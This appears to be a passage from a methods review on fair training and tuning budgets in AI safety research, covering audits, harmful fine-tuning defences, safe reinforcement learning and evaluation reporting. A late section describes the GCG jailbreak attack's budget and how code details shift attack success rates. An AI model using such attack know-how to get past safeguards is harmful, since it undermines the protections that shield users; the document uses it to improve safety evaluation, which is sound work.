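If 90% of papers don't report their budgets and half of the rest made unequal comparisons, the share of papers with unequal comparisons, $u$, could be anything from 5% to 95%. The share that reached a wrong conclusion because of this is smaller. It equals $u \times r$, where $r$ is the share of unequal comparisons whose conclusion would change with equal budgets. With invented values of 60% for $u$ and 10% for $r$, 6% of papers would be wrong for this reason.

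What counts as reporting also matters. Eimer and colleagues' checklist for reinforcement learning papers has separate entries for the range searched for each hyperparameter, the tuning budget and the seeds used for tuning. A paper that reports only its final settings would leave most of those entries blank.

### The closest audit of alignment papers

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for five research practices. Four were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, three about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two about the internal workings of networks, and one about robustness.

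| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites an independent check of its main claim | 0 | 0–28% |

None of these practices is about training or tuning budgets. Even complete reporting, in the code of practice that Navaie proposes alongside the audit, mainly means publishing null and negative results. The last row, on independent checks, is the most relevant, because independent retests revealed the mismatched stopping rules and weight decay in the TRADES comparison. An independent check could be a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study. If few alignment papers get such a check, most unequal comparisons would go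 unnoticed.

The audit is a pilot, and Navaie alone did the coding. A larger study with two coders and a random sample of at least 30 papers is under way. With 30 papers, an estimate near 50% would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 96 papers.

Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on a longer list of principles. One principle covers clear metrics, baselines that fit the claim and enough experimental detail. The average score on it was 1, or "partial", in all four research areas. The average for full reporting, including failures and conflicts of interest, was 0 in all four areas. The eight papers were not randomly selected, and a partial score could reflect a weak baseline or too little detail about the experiment.

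Pang and colleagues collected the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods. This evidence is more relevant, but it shows how settings differ between papers, not whether each paper's comparison with its own baseline was fair.

### Audits of other fields

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an audit of research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which are used to model things like fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers that claimed to solve these equations faster than standard numerical methods, and found that 60 of them (79%) understated how well the numerical methods perform.

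Safety researchers have similar incentives, since a new method is easier to publish if it beats the old one, but the 79% figure can't be assumed to apply to their papers. A numerical solver computes its answer directly from the equation and needs no training, so it can't be a weak baseline because its training was stopped too early. A weak solver baseline is more like a poorly tuned method, because someone has to choose a suitable solver and its settings. The audit also covered only papers that claimed a speed advantage, which are the most likely to have a weak baseline.

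A second audit, by Chandak and colleagues (2025), examined seven papers that reported better reasoning in language models after reinforcement learning. According to Stoltz and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gains, because the papers reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier evaluations had. Stoltz and colleagues suggest that such errors could come from things such as the wording of the prompt, a limit on answer length, or a program that fails to recognise correct answers.

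The fault in these papers was in the measurement, not in unequal training length or tuning, because the baseline was the model before the new training. The same fault could easily occur in safety research, where many papers also compare a model before and after training. If the judge misreads the original model's answers, a defence can appear to improve safety just by making the answers easier to read. Seven papers are too few to estimate how often this happens.

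In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) properly tuned simple methods to test claims about classifying items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, from their text and links. Three recent studies had reported excellent results with methods based on language models. Podstawski ran four simple methods on the same data, with 50 tuning trials each, and chose the settings using only validation data. The comparison covered 24 tasks, counting each dataset and training setup separately.

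Of the simple methods, Correct & Smooth had the smallest median gap, at 2.3 percentage points behind the best language-model result. It first classifies each item by its words, then adjusts the result using the labels of the item's neighbours. It beat the best language-model result or came within 3 points of it on 15 of the 24 tasks, but was about 11 points behind on a network of Reddit users. The simplest method, which ignored the links between items, came within 3 points on only three tasks.

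Podstawski set a demanding test for the simple methods by comparing each with whichever of several language-model methods had the best test score. But Podstawski did not retrain the language-model methods, so the study doesn't show how many trials they had received or whether more would have helped. The comparison also covers only three studies. The design would suit safety research well, although it would have to measure both harm and usefulness.

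Podstawski also found that baseline scores can be copied from one paper to another. In one of the three studies, all 32 baseline scores in one part of a table were identical to those in an earlier paper, apparently with no note that they had been copied. Scores for the same method on the same data differed by up to 12.5 points between papers, though the papers may have used different settings. A copied score reflects the training and tuning that produced it, which the researcher who copies it may not know.

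### Five recent safety studies

The table below covers five studies from 2026, chosen because they compare safety methods and describe their settings. They weren't sampled systematically, so the table can't be used to estimate how common unequal comparisons are. Two of the studies, *RobustRLlib* and CRAX, are benchmarks from earlier sections. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that blocks dangerous actions while a robot learns. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) and *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) propose defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model on harmful examples to remove its refusals.

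| Study | Training length | Tuning | Checkpoint reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustRLlib* | Unequal: 2 million steps for PPO, about 5 million for ATLA | Official settings for ATLA | Last, except for one algorithm |
| Tomilin and colleagues (CRAX) | Equal: 500 million steps | Shared settings in the ranking, with separate searches published | Last |
| Eisele and colleagues | Equal environment steps, counting the new method's initial data | Standard settings for the baselines; no number of trials listed with the new method's settings | Last in each round, for the new method |
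| Entesari and Fazlyab | Equal fine-tuning (20 epochs), but 3 or 20 epochs of safety training before it | Published settings for the baselines; nine combinations tried for the new method | Last, for the new method |
| Lu and colleagues | Equal: 20 epochs | Official settings for three baselines; six values of one setting tried for the new method | Last, for the new method |

Training length is mostly equal in these studies, but tuning is less equal. In both fine-tuning studies, the researchers used settings from earlier papers for the baselines but tried several settings for their own method, on a task that is also in their main results.

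Unequal tuning probably made little difference to the ranking in Lu and colleagues' comparison. Their defence penalises the model if its internal response to a few dangerous prompts drifts from the original. On a task of classifying film reviews, they chose a penalty weight of 50, which gave 5.8% harmful answers. Weights of 100 and 200 gave 7.2% and 4.1%, so the chosen weight wasn't the safest of the three. The best baseline gave 25.9%, and tuning would have to cut that by about 20 percentage points to match the defence.

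The choice of training length matters more in that study, even though it was the same for every defence. Lu and colleagues found that some of the older defences fail as early as the fifth epoch, while theirs lasts for 50. By 20 epochs, then, the baselines have already failed, and a comparison after two or three would probably have shown a smaller gap. They argue that users need long training to reach good task accuracy. If so, the later comparison is more useful.

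The result from Entesari and Fazlyab is more sensitive to tuning. Their method limits the share of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse. On a 4-billion-weight model trained on film reviews, it gave 34.0% harmful answers, compared with 36.3% for SafeLoRA, with almost the same task accuracy. This 2.3-point lead is smaller than the new method's standard deviation between seeds, which was 3.2 points. SafeLoRA's similarity threshold stayed at 0.5, and a different threshold might have closed the gap. The nine combinations of settings tried for the new method gave between 30.0% and 35.0% harmful answers, so its result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of setting.

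The safety training before the attack is a clearer confound. Two of the baselines, Vaccine and Booster, had 20 epochs, following their original recipes, while the other methods had three. With 5,000 examples in batches of ten, that is 10,000 gradient steps compared with 1,500. Vaccine and Booster ended with 68.8% and 66.5% harmful answers, worse than the 54.6% of a model with no defence. The extra steps may have raised or lowered these rates. Testing a model with 20 epochs of ordinary safety training would help to separate the effect of the defences from that of the longer training. Entesari and Fazlyab recognise this problem for another defence, Antibody, and say that its safety before the attack can't be credited to its objective alone.

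In the robot study, Eisele and colleagues avoided a common kind of head start. Their method begins with 30,000 recorded steps for a task of balancing a pole on a cart and 4 million for a walking robot, so they let PPO-Lagrangian and another baseline, DH-RL, train for the same number of steps before counting failures. The data still differed, because the recordings came from controllers that could already balance the pole or step forward, with random actions mixed in, while the baselines learned from their own attempts.

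Their account of computing time also shows that a paper can disclose a lot about its effort without revealing how that effort was divided. The whole project took 9,791 hours of processor time. The final runs of the new method and its variants took 1,280 hours, and ten runs of each baseline would take about 770 more at the listed speeds. The remaining 7,700 hours or so went to development and other runs, and the paper doesn't break them down between the new method and the baselines. If most of that time went into the new method, the comparison was unequal. But the new method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold, so tuning would have to eliminate about 99% of a baseline's failures to match it.

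### The same label for different training

Anyone who counts unequal comparisons in future will also have to define "equal", because two studies can describe their training in the same words and still train differently. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and so did Lu and colleagues. But the batch size was ten in one study and 32 in the other, which works out to 2,000 and about 630 gradient steps.

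Both studies tested Lisa, Booster and Vaccine on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models trained on film reviews, but they ranked the three methods differently. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Lisa was the safest, with 52.5% harmful answers, and Vaccine was the least safe, with 61.4%. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiment, Vaccine was the safest, with 85.1%, while Lisa had 88.7%. The number of steps is only one possible reason for the difference. Half of Entesari and Fazlyab's training examples were harmful, compared with a tenth of Lu and colleagues', and the two studies also used different safety training beforehand.

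Computing time can also differ, even when the number of epochs is the same. Entesari and Fazlyab's method takes roughly twice as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning because it computes a second gradient on safety examples. An auditor who checked only epochs would call the fine-tuning stage equal and miss this difference.

Some researchers report this second kind of comparison. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that also needs more computation per step than ordinary fine-tuning and several competing methods. They also compared the methods at equal training time, and say their defence remained competitive. That is a weaker claim than their main result, an average of 23.1% harmful answers across three models, against 26.2% for a strong baseline. Readers with a fixed amount of computing time can judge the method by the equal-time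 comparison.

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues ran separate learning-rate trials for each method, so such searches are also feasible. None of the other four studies in the table is known to have given every baseline its own learning-rate search.

### How often the conclusion changes

Retests have changed some rankings but not others. Better tuning reversed the ranking of PPO and DPO in academic research, while TRADES kept a small lead over ordinary adversarial training when both used the same weight decay. On one CRAX task, a smaller clipping range moved three methods ahead of the previous leader.

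*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reran an older comparison from general reinforcement learning, the one that introduced SAC. DDPG, an older algorithm and one of the original baselines, did significantly better with tuned settings than it had in the SAC paper. This is strong evidence that the original baseline was weaker than it could have been, though it doesn't by itself mean that DDPG is as good as SAC.

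The same study shows how choosing seeds can make a method look better than it is. It ran 30 seeds for each algorithm, and averaging only the best five brought the results much closer to those in the original paper. This doesn't prove that the SAC researchers selected their seeds, since other differences in the experiment could have raised their scores.

Podstawski's tests give a rough idea of how often a published lead holds up against a well-tuned simple method. Statistical tests were possible on 22 of the 24 tasks, and the language-model result was significantly better than Correct & Smooth on 12 of them and significantly worse on one. On the other nine, the difference was too small to be statistically significant, which doesn't show that the methods performed equally well.

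A serious procedural error can also have a small effect. Podstawski found that the released code for one study selected the learning rate and weight decay using test scores. Applying the same procedure to three simpler models raised their accuracy by 0.3 points on average and at most 0.9. The effect might be larger for the original method, but an auditor who counted this study as flawed would still know little about whether its conclusion was wrong.

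These cases cannot establish the value of $r$ for safety research. Researchers tend to retest comparisons they doubt, and a retest that overturns a famous result is easier to publish than one that confirms it. The share of reversals is therefore probably higher among published retests than among unequal comparisons in general. But the number of known reversals is probably too low, because most safety papers are never retested. An unbiased estimate would require drawing safety papers at random and rerunning their baselines with the same training and tuning as the new methods.

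## What to hold equal and what to report

The usual remedy for an unequal comparison is to give every method the same budget. The argument for this rule is short:

1. To claim that a method makes a system safer is to claim that it reduces harm when everything else stays the same.
2. The amount of training and tuning affects measured harm.
3. So a comparison supports the claim only if both methods received the same amount of training and tuning.

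Premise 2 is hard to dispute, given how much learning rates, clipping ranges and checkpoints have changed results. But the conclusion is slightly too strong. The premises require only that unequal effort doesn't explain the gap, and sometimes an unequal comparison is enough to establish this. *Show Your Work* gives the example of an older language model tuned with 1,500 rounds of automated search. If a new model beats it after a smaller search, the result holds, because more trials can only keep or improve the new model's best score. If the new model loses, the smaller search might be the reason.

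In safety research, this shortcut works for tuning if researchers choose settings using the same measure they report, but not for training length, because harm can rise as training continues.

### Steps, time or trials

"The same amount" can also mean several things, and different meanings can favour different methods. AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly training algorithms reach a target score, provides good evidence of this. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 settings of four algorithms on nine tasks, such as translation and image classification. In the table, an algorithm scores 1 on a task if it needed exactly the time allowed, and 2 if it needed half. Each entry is an average over the nine tasks.

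| Algorithm | Hyperparameters searched | Median setting | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo performed best at a typical setting, NAdamW when one setting had to serve every task, and Muon when researchers could tune it for each task. DiLoCo also had the highest expected score in searches of five or fewer trials, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it in larger searches. Some of these scores rely on extrapolated training curves, but the differences are large.

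Counting steps instead of time slightly raised the scores of DiLoCo and one version of Muon, because each of their steps achieves more but takes longer. Comparing methods at equal computing time also favors efficient code. Dividing Muon's extra calculations among the processors, instead of repeating them on each one, raised its benchmark score from 0.38 to 0.42 without changing the algorithm. A new safety method with rough research code could likewise lose an equal-time comparison to a baseline from a mature software library.

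Two methods given the same number of trials can use very different amounts of computation. *Show Your Work* compared two text classifiers and found that logistic regression did better with up to ten trials, while a neural network did better with more. But a training run took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, on different hardware. Logistic regression could have run about 250 trials in the time the network needed for ten.

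Two methods may also have different numbers of hyperparameters to tune. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gave a new reinforcement learning method and its baselines 30 tuning trials each, but the new method had two extra hyperparameters. These gave it more ways to improve, but 30 trials also covered a smaller share of its possible combinations of values, so it's unclear whether equal trials favoured the new method or the baselines.

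Systems given the same time budget can still run for different lengths of time. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems that choose and tune models automatically. The budget was a hard limit for two of them, but the third, the paper's own system, only checked it within its search loop. The paper recommends reporting the time each system actually took as well as its nominal budget.

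### A comparable chance to do well

Some researchers defend identical settings as the cleanest way to isolate a method's effect. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) gives its new method, MINT, the same network size, learning rate and batch size as a baseline built on SAC. It argues that any difference must then come from how MINT divides up its decisions.

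But shared settings can suit one method better than another, as they did in CRAX, and the paper describes such a setting. An earlier version of MINT collapsed on one benchmark when the training program continually rescaled rewards, because MINT's choice between types of action is unusually sensitive to rescaling. The researchers therefore turned rescaling off for every method, including the baselines. The settings remained equal, but the researchers chose this one because MINT needed it, and a baseline might have done better with rescaling on.

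The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) recommends instead that each algorithm get a comparable opportunity to perform well, even if the hyperparameters differ. This standard fits the purpose of most safety comparisons better, since nobody who deploys a method has to use another method's learning rate. But "comparable" is vague. *Show Your Work* points out that years of experience may have narrowed the search ranges for a popular method, a head start that is hard to measure. An established baseline may therefore have a better chance even when each method gets the same number of trials.

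Researchers can make the standard more precise by comparing methods at several tuning budgets. If the same method leads at every budget, the choice of budget doesn't matter; otherwise, researchers can report the budgets at which the lead changes. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Their robot-control rankings needed more trials than that to settle, but on tasks with a fixed list of actions, the ranking had moved most of the way to its final order after 10 to 25 trials.

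### Defences of unequal budgets

**Limited compute** is the most common excuse for a poorly tuned baseline. It justifies a small search, but seldom an unequal one, because a team that can run 40 trials can give two methods 20 each. A better search method can also reduce the compute needed. Eimer and colleagues found that automated tuners matched or beat hand-designed grid searches with less than a twelfth of the budget. A grid search over three values for each of seven hyperparameters takes 2,187 runs. The excuse is stronger when a single baseline run uses most of the available compute, but researchers can still say which method had the advantage and limit their claim accordingly.

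**Copying published numbers** saves even more compute, and it can be fair if the original experiment used the same data, training, tuning and stopping rule. The stopping rule is easy to overlook. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied algorithms that learn Atari games from little experience. Papers normally reported the score at the end of training, but the score for one algorithm, CURL, was based on the maximum during evaluation. CURL looked better than an older algorithm, DER, when their published scores were compared. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result. Podstawski recommends marking every copied number and copying only when the data splits, input features and tuning match.

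**Default performance** is legitimate to test, because many users never tune a method. But the new method then needs default settings too, and its developers shouldn't have chosen them using the test tasks.

Comparisons of **sample efficiency** can use unequal training lengths, but they need to count every training step, including those used for tuning. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, each tuning trial trained 20 agents for up to a million steps, so a 30-trial search could use 600 million steps to find settings for a million-step run. This may not matter in a simulator, but on a physical robot the search would cause far more wear and accidents than the final run.

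### What each claim needs

The right comparison therefore depends on what the paper claims.

| Claim | What to hold equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The method produces safer agents in the end | Chance to find good settings; stopping rule; enough training for both to level off | Number of steps |
| It learns safely from less experience | Target reward and cost; the way of counting tuning runs | Computing time per step |
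| It is cheaper to train | Hardware; target result; care taken over the code | Number of steps |
| It works without tuning | No tuning on the test tasks for any method | The default settings |
| It causes fewer accidents while learning | Number of steps; the way of counting accidents in tuning runs | Final performance |
| It makes a useful language model safer | Capability | Training length and settings |
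| One component causes the improvement | Everything except that component, with both versions tuned | Best settings of the two versions |

A paper can make several of these claims, but each one needs its own evidence. Even when a comparison is well matched, its result may not hold for larger models. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest new optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

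### Expected best score

Researchers have proposed several reporting rules that make unequal effort visible. *Show Your Work* recommends reporting the expected best validation score for each number of tuning trials, instead of a single best score. Readers can then compare two methods at the same number of trials, even if one had a much larger search.

Suppose that a random search has produced $N$ scores, $v_1$ to $v_N$, in ascending order. The estimate is

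$$\mathbb{E}[\text{max of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. For the scores 80, 84, 88 and 92, one trial gives the plain average, 86. For two trials, the four probabilities are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is

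$$\frac{80 \times 1 + 84 \times 3 + 88 \times 5 + 92 \times 7}{16} = 88.5.$$

For measures where lower is better, such as the harmfulness rate, researchers can list the scores from worst to best and use the same formula.

The calculation needs no extra training runs, and it can show how much tuning a published score required when the paper didn't report it. *Show Your Work* tuned BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a text, until its expected best score matched the published one. This took 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor. The original paper had not reported how its researchers chose the settings.

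Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula underestimates the expected best score on average, because it can draw the same trial twice. Their corrected version averages the best score over every set of $n$ different trials:

| Trials | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| 3 | 89.8 | 91.0 |
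| 4 | 90.5 | 92.0 |

The error is largest when $n$ is close to $N$. If a baseline has ten recorded trials and a new method has 100, a comparison at ten trials will understate the baseline's performance more than the new method's. Tang and colleagues also showed that the error can reverse a ranking. In a simulation with 25 trials per method, the original formula ranked a simpler text classifier above a better one.

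The corrected formula can still give imprecise estimates. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) found that different samples of 25 trials led to contradictory conclusions about the same two classifiers, so they put a confidence band around the whole curve. They first bound the probability $F(y)$ that one trial scores at most $y$, then raise both bounds to the power $k$ to bound the same probability for the best of $k$ trials. They also recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average resources a trial uses when models differ in size.

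But small searches produce wide bands. In one experiment in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands built from 48 trials were uninformative for searches of more than eight trials. The paper gets narrower bands by assuming that scores follow a simple curve near the best setting. All these methods assume a random search, so they don't apply directly when researchers tune by hand and use each result to choose the next setting.

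### Choosing by reward and cost

The expected best score needs one number per trial, but a safety experiment produces at least two. Suppose that three settings of a robot-control method give a reward of 30 with a cost of 40, a reward of 22 with a cost of 23, and a reward of 2 with a cost of 0. With a cost limit of 25, a researcher who selects on reward alone picks a setting that breaks the limit. Selecting on cost alone picks a robot that barely moves. Bista advises choosing by validation reward and cost together, with the cost judged against the limit. A simple version of this rule is

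$$h^* = \arg\max_{h\,:\,\hat J_C(h)\,\le\, d}\ \hat J_R(h),$$

which takes the highest estimated reward among the settings whose estimated cost stays within the limit. It picks the setting with a reward of 22.

Under this rule, a researcher who tries too few settings may wrongly conclude that a baseline can't be made safe. If only one setting in ten stays within the limit, a random search of five has a 41% chance of finding one, and a search of 20 has an 88% chance. The rule also tends to favor settings whose cost was low by luck, so the chosen setting needs a retest on new seeds.

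Researchers also have to decide how to summarise several runs of the same setting. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN, a standard algorithm, to balance a pole with four learning rates. The best learning rate was 1/1,024 judged by the best runs, 1/512 judged by the average and 1/128 for avoiding the worst failures. Researchers who claim that their method prevents rare disasters should select settings by the worst runs for every method, and choose this rule before seeing the results.

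### Intervals over seeds

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range for each overall score instead of a single number. To get the range, they randomly draw a new sample of runs for each task from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the overall score. They repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results. The range helps show when a gain may be due to lucky random seeds. They also compared each new algorithm with the older one it was reported to improve on, using a set of 16 video games. For several new algorithms, the estimated chance of beating the older one on a randomly chosen game was only 50% to 70%, and for one pair it was 40% to 50%.

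A confidence interval reflects random variation between runs, but not the effect of unequal training or tuning. Agarwal and colleagues found that their 95% intervals were too narrow with three runs per task.

They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of runs and averages the rest, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate. This needs care in safety research, because the extreme runs may be the ones that matter for accident costs. If eight of ten agents have a cost of 10 and two have a cost of 200, the interquartile mean is 10, well within a limit of 25, while the ordinary mean is 48. They also propose the performance profile, which suits costs better because it plots the share of runs above each possible score, so the two bad runs stay visible.

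### One setting for every task

Patterson and colleagues propose testing each algorithm with a single setting across a set of tasks. Researchers run every setting a few times on every task, then convert the scores to a common scale. They pick the setting with the highest average and rerun it many times with new seeds. This exposes methods that do well only because someone tuned them separately for each task. Gu and colleagues chose the slack in PCRPO separately for each task.

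In an experiment on six small tasks, the rule didn't change the ranking of four algorithms, but it revealed failures that separate tuning had hidden. A neural-network agent that had looked reliable did worse than choosing actions at random on two of the tasks.

The method also addresses the difficulty of tuning with few runs. Patterson and colleagues ran every algorithm and setting 250 times to find the correct ranking on each task, then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned separately for each task with fewer runs. The table gives the share that reported a wrong ranking on three of the tasks:

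| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWorld | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing one setting by its average over all tasks needs fewer runs, because averaging cancels some of the noise. But it works poorly when there is a cost limit, since a low cost on one task doesn't make up for breaking the limit on another. A version for safety methods would have to rule out settings that break the limit on any task before comparing rewards. It would also only measure how well a method works with one setting for every task, while a user with a single robot can tune for that robot.

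### Fixed tuning rules in AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf's rules specify the tuning budget. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf with two separate competitions. In the "external tuning" competition, each entry declares one search space for all tasks and gets 20 trials per task. The organisers repeat this search five times and use the median training time. In the "self-tuning" competition, an entry gets no outside trials, and any tuning counts towards its training time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) explains that the first competition imitates a team with a few machines working in parallel, and the second imitates fully automatic tuning on one machine.

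The rules also restrict prior tuning. Developers may use a search that takes a lot of compute to find a default, because that default has to work on every task. They may not write code that recognises a particular task and looks up its best settings. Some test tasks are variants that the organisers pick at random after the entries are final.

These rules make it harder for a method to win just because its baseline was neglected. In the latest self-tuning results, Kasimbeg and colleagues ranked 13 entries. The second-place entry was named after AdEMAMix, a newer algorithm, but the algorithm's distinctive component needed 500,000 steps to switch on fully, and no task lasted much beyond 113,000. The entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. It scored 0.52, while an entry that actually used the new component scored 0.25. Equal rules ranked the entries fairly, but someone still had to check what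 each entry did before crediting the method it was named after.

Fixed rules still leave some arbitrary choices, such as the target scores. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12% easier, one version of Muon rose from sixth place to first. The rules can also require a lot of computing time. Under the original time limits, running 100 external-tuning trials on each of eight tasks could take about 11,600 hours on the benchmark's eight-processor machine for a single entry. AlgoPerf excludes reinforcement learning, which its designers thought might need a different protocol. A safe reinforcement learning version would need targets for both reward and cost.

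### Equal attacks on language models

For language models, the effort spent on testing can be as unequal as the effort spent on training. A defence that faces a short attack will usually look safer than an equally good one that faces a long attack. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) gives guidelines for safety evaluations, including tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It recommends comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate.

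The budget is often large. GCG, an automated attack that adjusts a prompt's text step by step, uses 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues found that it achieves substantial success rates with far fewer steps, although other papers have called it inefficient because of the default budget. An attack can therefore be a badly tuned baseline too.

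Small differences in code also affect results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable versions of the surrounding code, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without a system message. A defence could appear to block a third of attacks because its developers formatted the prompts differently.

Their other guidelines deal with measurement. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%, so they ask authors to report uncertainty and use full datasets. They compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models, so they recommend using several judges and having a person check a sample, perhaps 100 answers, for each new attack or defence. They also want authors to report how often each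 defence refuses harmless requests, for the same reason that a robot's cost should be reported with its reward.

### Checklists, adoption and cost

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has turned some of these proposals into questions for authors. It asks whether they gave all the training details, including how they chose the hyperparameters, and whether they reported error bars over seeds and the total compute used. Under the NeurIPS (2022) guidelines, instructions for reproducing the main results should cover the baselines as well as the new method.

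These questions can expose missing information about tuning, but they don't require equal tuning. An author could truthfully describe a search of 100 settings for the new method and a copied default for the baseline. *paper information checklist*, a copy of the NeurIPS instructions, says that authors may answer "no" if they give a proper reason, such as the amount of computing that error bars require. Reviewers consider the answers, but a poor answer doesn't by itself lead to rejection.

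Other venues have adopted similar lists. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on those of NeurIPS and *Show Your Work*. NAACL 2021, a conference in the same field, used a *Reproducibility Checklist* to ask for the average runtime or energy use of each method and a validation score for every test result. Before these lists, only 10% of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 stated the number of tuning trials.

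The adoption of checklists doesn't show that they work. Agarwal and colleagues welcomed the NeurIPS checklist's question about error bars in 2021, yet Beyer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that safety evaluations still rarely report uncertainty. This is only weak evidence against checklists, since many safety papers appear outside NeurIPS and reporting might have been even worse without the checklist. Nobody appears to have tested whether checklists lead authors to tune their baselines better.

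Change is slow partly because careful comparisons tend to produce more modest claims. Agarwal and colleagues think researchers would have more reason to make careful comparisons if conferences and reviewers required them. Beyer and colleagues go further, calling for mandatory guidelines for each subfield and for reviewers to reject papers that ignore them.

Beyer and colleagues also present the case against stricter standards. Larger tests make it harder for university groups to take part, while small ones let researchers try ideas quickly. Fifty prompts were enough to show that one new attack almost always worked. Other fields have also made rapid progress with flawed measures. These are good reasons to allow small early experiments, but weaker reasons to accept a claim that one defence is a few points safer than another. Small experiments also create work for later researchers, who have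 to rerun every baseline when each paper uses its own selection of prompts. As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues suggest providing a small subset of each dataset for development, while still requiring the full set for main claims.

### What a safety comparison should disclose

- How long each method trained, in steps, and its average runtime, which is on the *Show Your Work* checklist. If the budget was a time limit, the paper should also give the time actually used, as *Winning by Peeking* recommends.
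- The range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of trials and the search method, for baselines as well as the new method. These items also come from *Show Your Work*.
- The best score at each number of trials, with the confidence bands that Lourie and colleagues developed.
- The rule for choosing settings, covering both reward and cost, as Bista advises.
- Whether each score comes from the end of training or from the best point along the way, a difference that misled readers in the case of CURL, according to Agarwal and colleagues.
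- The seeds used for tuning and the separate seeds used for testing, as Eimer and colleagues recommend.
- The number of test runs, an interval for each overall score and the result of every run, all of which Agarwal and colleagues ask for.
- Whether each method used one setting throughout or a different one for each task, the distinction that Patterson and colleagues built their benchmark around.
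- Which baseline numbers the authors copied from other papers, as Podstawski recommends.
- For language models, the attack budget, the judges and the rate of refusing harmless requests, following Beyer and colleagues.
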